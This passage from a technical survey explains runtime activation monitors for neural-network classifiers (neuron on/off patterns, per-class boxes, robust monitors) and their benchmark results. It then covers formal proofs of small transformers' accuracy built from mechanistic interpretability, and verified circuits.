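Any proof that assumes an internal property, as the Audi proof does, needs a runtime monitor to test that property on every input. The test adds little computation because the network already produces the activations being tested. The harder problems are deciding which activations to accept and what to do when an input fails the test.

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a monitor for ordinary software can often compare the system's state directly with a requirement. A monitor for a car's camera network can't, because the car has no independent record of whether a pedestrian is there. It has to rely on indirect signs of an error, such as disagreement with another sensor, an object that vanishes between frames, or unusual activations. Researchers use activation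 monitors both to check the assumption of a proof and to warn of unfamiliar inputs, but most experiments test only the warnings.

### Storing on/off states

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, monitor the on/off states of neurons in a layer near the output. After training, they run the network on the training images again. Whenever it classifies an image correctly, they add the combination of on/off states to a set for that class. When the network is in use, the monitor looks up the set for the predicted class and raises an alarm if the current combination isn't in it. Unlike a mined pattern for a digit, which is one list of required states, this set can hold many unrelated combinations.

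New images often produce combinations that differ slightly from the stored ones, so the monitor can also accept near matches. The Hamming distance between two combinations is the number of neurons whose states differ, and the parameter γ is the largest distance the monitor tolerates. Suppose a class's training images produced only two combinations of three neurons a, b and c, written 100 and 110, where 1 means on and 0 means off:

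| a, b, c | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | alarm | accept |
| 001 | alarm | alarm |
| 010 | alarm | accept |
| 011 | alarm | alarm |
| 100 | accept | accept |
| 101 | alarm | accept |
| 110 | accept | accept |
| 111 | alarm | accept |

At γ = 0, the monitor accepts an input only if a is on and c is off. At γ = 1, it raises an alarm only if a is off and c is on. At γ = 2, it accepts everything, so it is useless.

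The set grows quickly in a real layer. With 40 neurons, each stored combination has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka store the set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one neuron at a time and merges branches that lead to the same result. To add the neighbours of 100, the program replaces each digit in turn with a dash, meaning "on or off", which gives –00, 1–0 and 10–. Checking an input then takes at most one step per neuron.

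These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. In larger layers, the monitor can check only the neurons that most influence the class's score. For the last hidden layer, these are usually the neurons with the largest weights into that score.

One test used an MNIST digit classifier with 98.81% accuracy on validation images, and monitored the 40 neurons of its last hidden layer. If the validation set was MNIST's usual 10,000 test images, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

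| γ | Alarms | Alarms on correctly classified images | Errors caught, of 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 684 | 82 (69%) |
| 1 | 201 | 157 | 44 (37%) |
| 2 | 60 | 41 | 19 (16%) |

At γ = 2, about 32% of the images that set off an alarm were misclassified, compared with 1.2% of all images. But the monitor raised no alarm for 100 of the 119 errors.

The second test used a classifier of German traffic signs. The monitor covered only stop signs and checked 21 of the 84 neurons in a layer. Raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced the alarm rate from 32.92% to 4.58% and increased the share of alarms that were for misclassified images from 10.13% to 54.54%. These percentages match counts from just 240 images, with eight misclassified images among the alarms at γ = 0 and six at γ = 3, so they are weak evidence that the monitor worked better here than on digits. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka don't report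 how many misclassified images the monitor missed. They also tried the method on a motorway system that picks out the car in front, but give no figures for it.

They recommend raising γ on validation data until an alarm is likely to mean an error. That makes sense for a warning system, but a larger γ makes a proof more work, because the verifier has to establish the output property for every combination the monitor accepts. In the three-neuron example, raising γ to 1 increases the number of combinations from two to six.

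### Drawing boxes around each class

On/off states leave out how strongly a neuron responds. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead record activation ranges, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues did for the Audi network, but separately for each class. They cluster the activations of the correctly classified training images in a class, and for each cluster they store a box containing each neuron's lowest and highest values. The monitor accepts an input if its activations fall inside any box for the predicted class. This works with any activation function, whereas storing on/off states suits ReLU networks best.

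If the training inputs for class 1 in the small network from earlier are (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1), then n1 takes the values 0.5, 0.3 and 1, and n2 is always 0. The box is therefore 0.3 to 1 for n1 and 0 for n2. At (1.5, −1.5), n1 is 1.5, which is outside the box, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the network's output is correct. A monitor that checks only whether each neuron is on or off would accept this input, because n1 is on and n2 is off, as in training.

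Clustering keeps the boxes from covering large regions with no training data. If a fourth training input gave n1 a value of 5, a single box would run from 0.3 to 5 and accept n1 = 3, which is far from any value seen in training. Two boxes, one for each cluster, would exclude n1 = 3.

Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and then tested them on images from all the classes. For example, a network might be trained on five digits and tested on all ten. They used MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs. They present detection and false alarm rates as bar charts without exact figures, so it's hard to compare them closely with other results.

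On MNIST, boxes in four layers took 8 seconds to build, plus 159 seconds for clustering, which happens only once, before the monitor goes into use. Checking 10,000 images then took 2 seconds. Storing on/off states for a single layer took 48 seconds, and checking the images took 17. This method ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

Henzinger and colleagues could remove every false alarm in a test with five known digits by enlarging the boxes by 9%, but they took this figure from the test results, and new images might need a different one. In another experiment, they simulated a larger training set by adding the test images of known classes to the boxes. This was certain to eliminate the false alarms, because the monitor never rejects an input that helped to build it. The larger boxes often still detected nearly as many unfamiliar images as before, which is a more informative result.

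### Allowing for small changes

Cheng (2020) later put a monitor on a network that steers a vehicle around a laboratory race track. Slight changes in the light over a day could set off false alarms, so Cheng used bound propagation to build the monitor (*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*).

An ordinary monitor stores the activations that each training input produces. Cheng's version computes and stores a range for each neuron, containing every activation possible when the input changes by up to Δ. If the monitor uses on/off states, a neuron whose range is entirely above zero counts as on, and one that stays at zero counts as off. If the range allows both, the monitor accepts either state.

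If (1.5, −1.5) is the small network's only training input, an ordinary monitor on the first hidden layer stores "h1 on, h2 off". At (1.5, −1.2), h2 is 0.3, so this harmless change sets off an alarm. With Δ = 0.5, h1 stays between 2 and 4 but h2 can be on or off, so the new monitor stores "h1 on, h2 free" and accepts the changed input. Setting γ = 1 would also have prevented the alarm, but it would have accepted "both off", which no change of up to 0.5 can produce.

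Cheng proves that an input within Δ of any training input never raises an alarm. The difference can be measured between the inputs themselves or between their activations at an earlier layer. The result follows from the soundness of bound propagation.

The guarantee covers only when the monitor will not raise a warning. If a change smaller than Δ makes the network misclassify a training image, a monitor with one stored set for all classes is guaranteed to miss that error. The ranges are also over-approximations, so the monitor may accept activations that no small change could produce.

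In a preliminary test on the track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, that is an average of one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of one every 16. Cheng reports that the monitor detected unfamiliar scenes, such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, at roughly the same rate as before, but doesn't give the rate. Some other monitors raised no false alarms, but they also raised hardly any alarms on the unfamiliar scenes.

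### What an alarm establishes

Barring software bugs, a monitor can determine with certainty whether an input's activations are in the stored set. If the on/off monitor raises an alarm, no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a combination within γ of the current one. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka argue that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify than a detector that is itself a trained network.

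But an alarm doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong. On MNIST at γ = 2, two-thirds of the alarms were for images the network had classified correctly, and most of its errors raised no alarm. The link between activations outside the set and mistakes is statistical, and it has to be measured again for each network and each source of inputs.

Henzinger and colleagues call a set of boxes converged if no further input from a known class could enlarge it. With converged boxes, an alarm would show that the input doesn't belong to the predicted class. A finite sample can't confirm convergence, though, because the next image might enlarge a box.

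The monitor's acceptance guarantees the output property only if a verifier has proved that property for every activation in the stored set, so the monitor and the proof must use the same set. If an engineer widens the ranges slightly to avoid false alarms, the verifier has to prove the property again for the wider ranges.

Some changes that make a monitor better at detecting unfamiliar inputs also make it unsuitable for checking a proof's assumption. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a variant that raises an alarm only if more than a set number of neurons, such as two, leave their ranges. This may well reduce false alarms, but the proof doesn't cover an input that puts even one neuron out of range. An engineer could run a strict check for the proof and a separate, more tolerant one for unfamiliar inputs.

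### How well monitors detect unfamiliar inputs

An outside test of the box method gave poor results. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested it and two other monitors with a small convolutional network on 79 datasets, which included new classes, noise, bad weather and adversarial examples. When the network was trained on German traffic signs, the box monitor caught 89% of unfamiliar Belgian signs but also rejected 61% of the familiar German ones. With heavy snow added to CIFAR-10 images, it rejected practically everything.

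Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the three monitors "are no more accurate than a random monitor". They also scored the system when it discards every answer that sets off an alarm, using a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for guessing. On ordinary traffic signs, the network scored 0.96 alone and 0.64 with the box monitor. The other two monitors lowered the score even more.

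For this benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues reduced each layer's activations to two dimensions before drawing the boxes, whereas the original method, by Henzinger and colleagues, checks every neuron in the layer. The benchmark is therefore an imperfect test of the original method, although checking fewer values would normally cause fewer false alarms, not more.

A monitor's ranking also depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar input used to test it. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool with 19 monitors and compares most of them on a network trained on MNIST. It scores each monitor by AUROC, the probability that the monitor rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. GradNorm was the best at detecting random noise, with 89%, but scored 0% on digits with inverted colours. MDS scored 62% on the noise and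 100% on the inverted digits. Engineers who test monitors on only one kind of unfamiliar image may therefore choose one that fails on another kind.

Box monitors have no AUROC in this comparison because they only accept or reject. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes/no answer with a score. One version counts how many monitored values fall outside the nearest box for the predicted class, and another adds up how far outside they are. The method also monitors several layers. For convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter all over the image, it records summaries such as the share of positions where the filter's output is positive.

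The developers ran their own comparison of these scores with established detectors, but used the networks and datasets supplied by OpenOOD, a public benchmark. For CIFAR-10, the version that adds up distances had an AUROC of 95.2% on very different images, such as handwritten digits, compared with 93.0% for the best established method of a similar type. On more similar photographs, the two were almost equal, at 90.7% and 90.6%.

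The false-alarm rates are far too high for a monitor in a car. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, that version also rejects about 18% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images if the unfamiliar ones are very different, and 34% if they are similar. On the full ImageNet collection with similar unfamiliar images, the best box score rejected 66% of ordinary images. The best competing method in that test rejected 60%, so the problem isn't specific to boxes.

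Monitoring more layers doesn't always help. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, monitoring convolutional layers as well as the last hidden layer raised the AUROC from 83.5% to 88.0% on images very different from those in the dataset, but lowered it from 79.6% to 77.5% on similar images. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to edges and textures, which similar photographs share.

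All of these tests use inputs that nobody designed to get past the monitor, and inputs chosen against a monitor can satisfy its check.

### How much a clean test shows

When a monitor supports a proof, its alarm rate on ordinary inputs is the share of those inputs that the proof doesn't cover, so the rate matters even if every alarm is for a correct prediction. An engineer can measure it without labels by running the network on new inputs and counting the alarms.

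Suppose there are none. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent inputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Dividing 3 by 3,000 clean inputs gives the 95% limit of about 0.1% used earlier for missed bends. Supporting a claim of at most one violation in a million inputs would take about three million clean inputs.

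The inputs must be new, because the inputs used to build the monitor can never violate it. They must also be independent, which is hard to achieve with video. At ten images a second, 3,000 consecutive frames cover five minutes of a single drive, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate images.

The bound also applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs. If a test on a dry motorway finds no violations, that doesn't limit the violation rate in snow. The bound therefore can't replace the monitor, whose main use is to detect when conditions have changed.

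Assuming that a neuron's activations follow a bell curve would reduce the testing needed. About 99.7% of them would then lie within three standard deviations of the average. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan recommend the more cautious Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite spread but guarantees only 89% for the same range.

### After an alarm

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) lists three fallbacks for robots after an alarm: hand control to a simpler but safe system, hand it to a human operator, or switch to a fail-safe mode. For a car, Cheng mentions reducing what the system tries to do or driving more conservatively.

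A claim that the whole car is safe also needs an argument that the fallback is safe on the inputs the monitor rejects. That argument is weak if the fallback depends on the same network, or on a camera obscured by the same fog.

The monitor must also detect errors quickly. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres between frames at ten frames per second, and 30 metres if the alarm comes a second late. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan warn that even full braking may not prevent a collision if the monitor detects an error too late. A human driver who has stopped paying attention will need still more time to react.

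Frequent false alarms limit which fallbacks are practical. A car that braked hard every 80 seconds, the average interval between false alarms on Cheng's track, would be dangerous. An engineer could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but until then the car would be acting on outputs that the proof doesn't cover. A milder response, such as slowing down a little or giving another sensor more weight, is easier to repeat that often.

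Alarms also help the people who maintain the network. If they become more frequent over weeks, the roads or the weather may now differ from the training data, and Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggest treating the increase as a sign that the network needs an update. Retraining changes the activations, so the developers then have to rebuild the stored set and repeat any proof that relied on it.

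## Proofs built on an account of how a small transformer works

A proof needs no runtime monitor if it establishes, for every possible input, each internal fact it relies on. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The internal facts come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network by working out what each part computes.

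For ACAS Xu, a decision tree picked the internal property used to split the proof. Gross and colleagues instead studied the trained weights and formed a theory of how the network gets its answers. Their proofs had to bound how far the real network departs from that theory.

### A transformer that picks the largest number

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer, about 8,300 weights and no ReLU neurons, so the internal facts are about intermediate values other than ReLU activations.

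An embedding first turns each number into a list of 32 values that also reflects its position. The attention step then compares the last number with all four and gives each an attention score. A softmax turns these scores into shares. Each number contributes to 64 output scores, one for each possible answer, in proportion to its share. The last number also adds a little to the output scores through a path that skips attention. The network's answer is the number with the highest output score.

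Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starts. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all inputs, and all worked in much the same way. They give larger numbers more attention, and attention to a number raises that number's output score. On average, a number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the number just below it. Full attention on a number puts its output score about 21.7 above the others.

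With these averages, the input (33, 37, 35, 32) gives 37 about 91% of the attention, so 37 has the highest output score by a wide margin. The hardest inputs contain several copies of the number just below the largest. For (36, 36, 37, 36), 37 gets only 53.4% of the attention, so its output score leads that of 36 by (0.534 − 0.466)·21.7, or about 1.5. Small effects such as the direct path can determine the result when the lead is this small.

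### Grouping the inputs

The simplest proof runs the network on all 64^4 inputs, nearly 17 million, and counts the right answers. This takes about a minute and gives the exact accuracy. But each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64. For sequences of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3.

The "cubic" proof checks only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other value. To cover (33, 37, 35, 32), it checks (33, 37, 33, 32) and (35, 37, 35, 32). If the network is right on both, it must also be right on the original sequence.

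The reason is easiest to see if we ignore position. Take any wrong answer and ask how far its output score is ahead of the right answer's. Let v(x) be the lead that full attention on x would give it, and let w(x) be the weight of x before the softmax divides by the total. If A and B collect the terms for 37 and 32, then:

lead(33, 35) = (A + w(33)·v(33) + w(35)·v(35)) / (B + w(33) + w(35))

The numerator and denominator of this fraction are the averages of those for (33, 33) and (35, 35). Since the denominators are positive, the fraction for the mixed sequence lies between the other two. The direct path adds the same amount to all three because the last number is the same. So if the wrong answer scores lower than the right one in both of the simpler sequences, it also does in the mixed one. The full proof also allows for the worst effect that position could have.

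A case now consists of the largest number, the last number, the other value and how many copies of it there are. Counting these cases shows the saving:

| Possible numbers | Sequence length | All inputs | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 760 |
| 64 | 4 | 16,777,216 | 178,816 |
| 64 | 20 | about 10^36 | 1,576,576 |

The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (how many different numbers can appear), but only linearly with the sequence length. For sequences of four numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% on average across the 151 networks. Gross and colleagues also trained 604 networks on longer sequences. For those that read 20 numbers, the proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4%.

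These guarantees cover every input, and each proof counts the model as wrong on any input it can't settle. Each proof has two parts: a program that computes a bound from the weights, and a written argument that the bound is valid for any weights. Gross and colleagues wrote the argument by hand and did not check it with a proof assistant. They also left the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic to future work.

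### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Apart from brute force and the cubic proof, all of them avoid going through every combination of three numbers. The table gives a selection, with the number of arithmetic operations as a measure of proof length:

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
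| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with cheap approximations of attention and the direct path | 2^21 | 28.3% |

A sub-cubic proof saves time by looking at two numbers at once and adding up the worst cases. But, as with intervals, the worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose the margin is f(x, y) + g(y, z), with these values:

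- If y = 1, f is 0 and g is 10 or 11, depending on z.
- If y = 2, f is 10 and g is 0 or 1, depending on z.

The margin is never below 10, but adding the separate minimums of f and g gives 0. Gross and colleagues first move the average of g for each y into f. The new f has a minimum of 10.5, and what is left of g is never below −0.5, so the bound is 10. This trick accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2%.

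The sub-cubic proofs also fail to cover some inputs where another number is too close to the largest. A proof that failed to cover every sequence containing a different number within 5 of the largest could guarantee an accuracy of at most (59/64)^4, or about 72%, even for a perfect network.

Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but tightness also depended on how accurate the theory was. According to the theory, attention hardly depends on the last number, so the 64 × 64 table of attention scores should have nearly identical rows. In the trained networks, the strongest pattern in this table was about 620 times as strong as the next. When this ratio was higher, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

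### Small errors that add up

Some parts of the networks seem to do nothing useful. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on the attention scores, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. An experimenter can then ignore that effect, but someone writing a proof has to assume that anything the theory doesn't explain lowers accuracy as much as it could.

This assumption makes the error bound much looser when errors pass through several steps. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. To save time, Gross and colleagues tried to approximate the matrices separately and bound the remaining error, instead of multiplying them all together. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

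For example, if the four matrices contained only +1 and −1, chosen at random, each entry of their product would be a sum of 32^3 = 32,768 terms, each either +1 or −1. Most of the terms would cancel, so the sum would typically have a magnitude of about 181, but a bound based only on the size of each term would have to allow for 32,768.

Gross and colleagues call these leftovers "structureless noise" and regard the way they compound as a key obstacle. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a network cancel. Without one, the proof has to include the full calculation.

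### How to read a loose bound

Brute-force checking shows that these networks are wrong on fewer than one input in a thousand, so nearly all of the gap between the 70.2% guarantee and 100% comes from the proof, not from the networks' mistakes.

Gross and colleagues propose grading an explanation by both the length and the tightness of the proof built on it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to judge any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it. This is partly justified because a wrong explanation leaves a larger gap between theory and network for the proof to bound. But the trick with averages doubled the guarantee without changing the main account of how the network finds the largest number. A loose bound may therefore result from a poor explanation, crude inequalities or noise that no explanation covers.

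A tight bound can also come with little understanding. Brute force gives the tightest bound possible without explaining how the network works. Gross told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the cubic proof needs only slightly more understanding. It relies on the network getting the right answer by attending to a single number, and it treats everything else as error. The fairest comparison is between two explanations that people have turned into proofs of the same length with equal care.

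### Modular addition

ReLU neurons are harder to summarise than attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons and roughly 200,000 weights. The transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and outputs the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

The network represents numbers as positions on a circle. Each neuron has an angle φ for its input, and Yip and colleagues found that the angle for its output is almost exactly 2φ. They showed that the sum over neurons then approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

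∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under the curve.

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear part, which they handle separately, and an absolute value. The curve for the absolute-value part has a slope of at most 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's angle it can differ from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these differences takes one pass over the neurons and gives a bound that holds for all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

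For the four frequencies in their main network, the guaranteed relative error was between 48% and 70%, while the true error was between 3% and 5%. Yip and colleagues count any bound below 100% as informative. They don't know an efficient way to show how overlaps between rectangles make up for gaps elsewhere. The bound applies to the error in the integral, not the share of sums the network gets right.

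The integral is an incomplete explanation. It predicts that a frequency k helps little when k(a − b) is close to π, but the network's output scores don't show this weakness. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a smaller wave in the same neurons, at twice the frequency, which helps the correct answer in exactly those cases.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a stronger result about accuracy, but for idealised networks rather than any particular trained one. As the hidden layer of these idealised networks grows without limit, they almost surely get every sum right.

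### Circuits with formal guarantees

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is thought to carry out a task. Researchers usually test one by fixing the activations of all the other components, for instance at zero, and comparing the outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier to make this comparison for every input in a neighbourhood of each sample.

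In the small network from earlier, h1 and n1 might be a circuit for the square around (1.5, −1.5). At the centre, h2 and n2 are zero, so fixing them at zero changes nothing. At the corner (2, −1), h2 is 1, and y1 is 1.3 in the full network but 1.5 in the circuit. If the largest acceptable difference is 0.1, the circuit passes a test at the centre, but a verifier rejects it because the difference at the corner is 0.2.

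Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two sets of outputs stay close. Their search removes components from the whole network one at a time, as Coarsen did with the neurons in an activation pattern. They compared the results with circuits from the same search using samples instead of proofs:

| Task | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the neighbourhood | Average size, sampled and proved | Average time, sampled and proved |
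|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 neurons | 0.3 s and 612 s |
| Small colour photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 filters | 0.2 s and 2,971 s |
| German traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 filters | 0.1 s and 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 filters | 0.01 s and 180 s |

All the proved circuits hold throughout the neighbourhood, because the search never drops a component without a proof. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so the main drawback is the extra computing time. But these are small vision networks, and the guarantee covers only inputs close to the chosen images. The proofs also show only that the circuit agrees with the network, which may itself be wrong.

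Fixing the other components at zero is somewhat arbitrary, since they may never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also let those components take any values that occur in the neighbourhood. Only 38% to 58% of the circuits found by fixing activations at zero passed this test.

Dropping components one at a time can also miss a smaller circuit, as it does with the cancelling neurons n3 and n4. Removing either one changes y1 by up to 200 on the square, so the search keeps both, even though removing them together changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit must pass both kinds of test and if any values the components can take separately can also occur together. The neurons n3 and n4 don't meet the second condition, because n3 is always twice n4.

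### The prospects for large language models

Gross told Filan in early 2025 that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling up the proofs. He said the tedious part of the work on the largest-number task, bounding the differences between matrices, had carried over unchanged to modular addition and to a related study of group operations. He expects it to apply to most networks that multiply matrices. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides for a talk by the group, suggests that an AI system could produce explanations of other networks, and that people could grade these by the proofs they led to, without having to trust the system.

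The obstacles are still severe. A language model's vocabulary may have 50,000 entries, so a cubic proof would have to cover about 10^14 combinations of three, and the existing cubic proof is for a network with a single attention layer. Non-linear layers add many more cases. Further training designed to suppress the noise might remove some of it, but the rest comes from components that are useful on other inputs. For those, Gross suggests rearranging the network so that the interference follows a pattern that a proof can bound with little computation, though nobody has shown how to do this for a language model.

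A proof of this kind also needs an explanation to start from. Gross and colleagues say that whether their approach can scale is an open question, and that the answer depends largely on whether mechanistic interpretability can scale. Hadad and colleagues' method relies less on human explanations, but it can't handle networks too large for the verifier.

Gross's team had begun to try the idea on small language models with crosscoders, which are auxiliary networks that describe a model's activations across all its layers as combinations of "features". The proof would use this description in place of the model and bound the resulting error, which would require checking how each pair of features interacts. Gross expected that the final bounds would "almost certainly" be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as texts in the dataset. The team planned to use the error terms mainly to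 find features that interact in ways the crosscoder doesn't capture.

Even a tight bound from that project would cover only the model's average performance on a chosen set of texts. Running the model on those texts gives the exact average, and finding the proof requires doing that anyway. The proof would therefore be useful mainly as a test of the explanation. Gross said that the project first sought proofs for their own sake and moved towards measuring explanations because proofs were so hard to get.

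An average can also hide rare but dangerous behaviour. Gross answers that these proofs divide the inputs into cases, so a user can give the dangerous cases more weight or require that none of them fail. He concedes that the bounds might then be much worse.

Another option is to prove what the theory explains and estimate the noise by sampling. Gross thinks this is promising, and his 2024 paper with Agrawal and others suggests a similar move from worst-case to typical-case guarantees. Sampling might avoid the rapid growth in the error bounds, but it could miss the rare combination of errors that makes the model fail.
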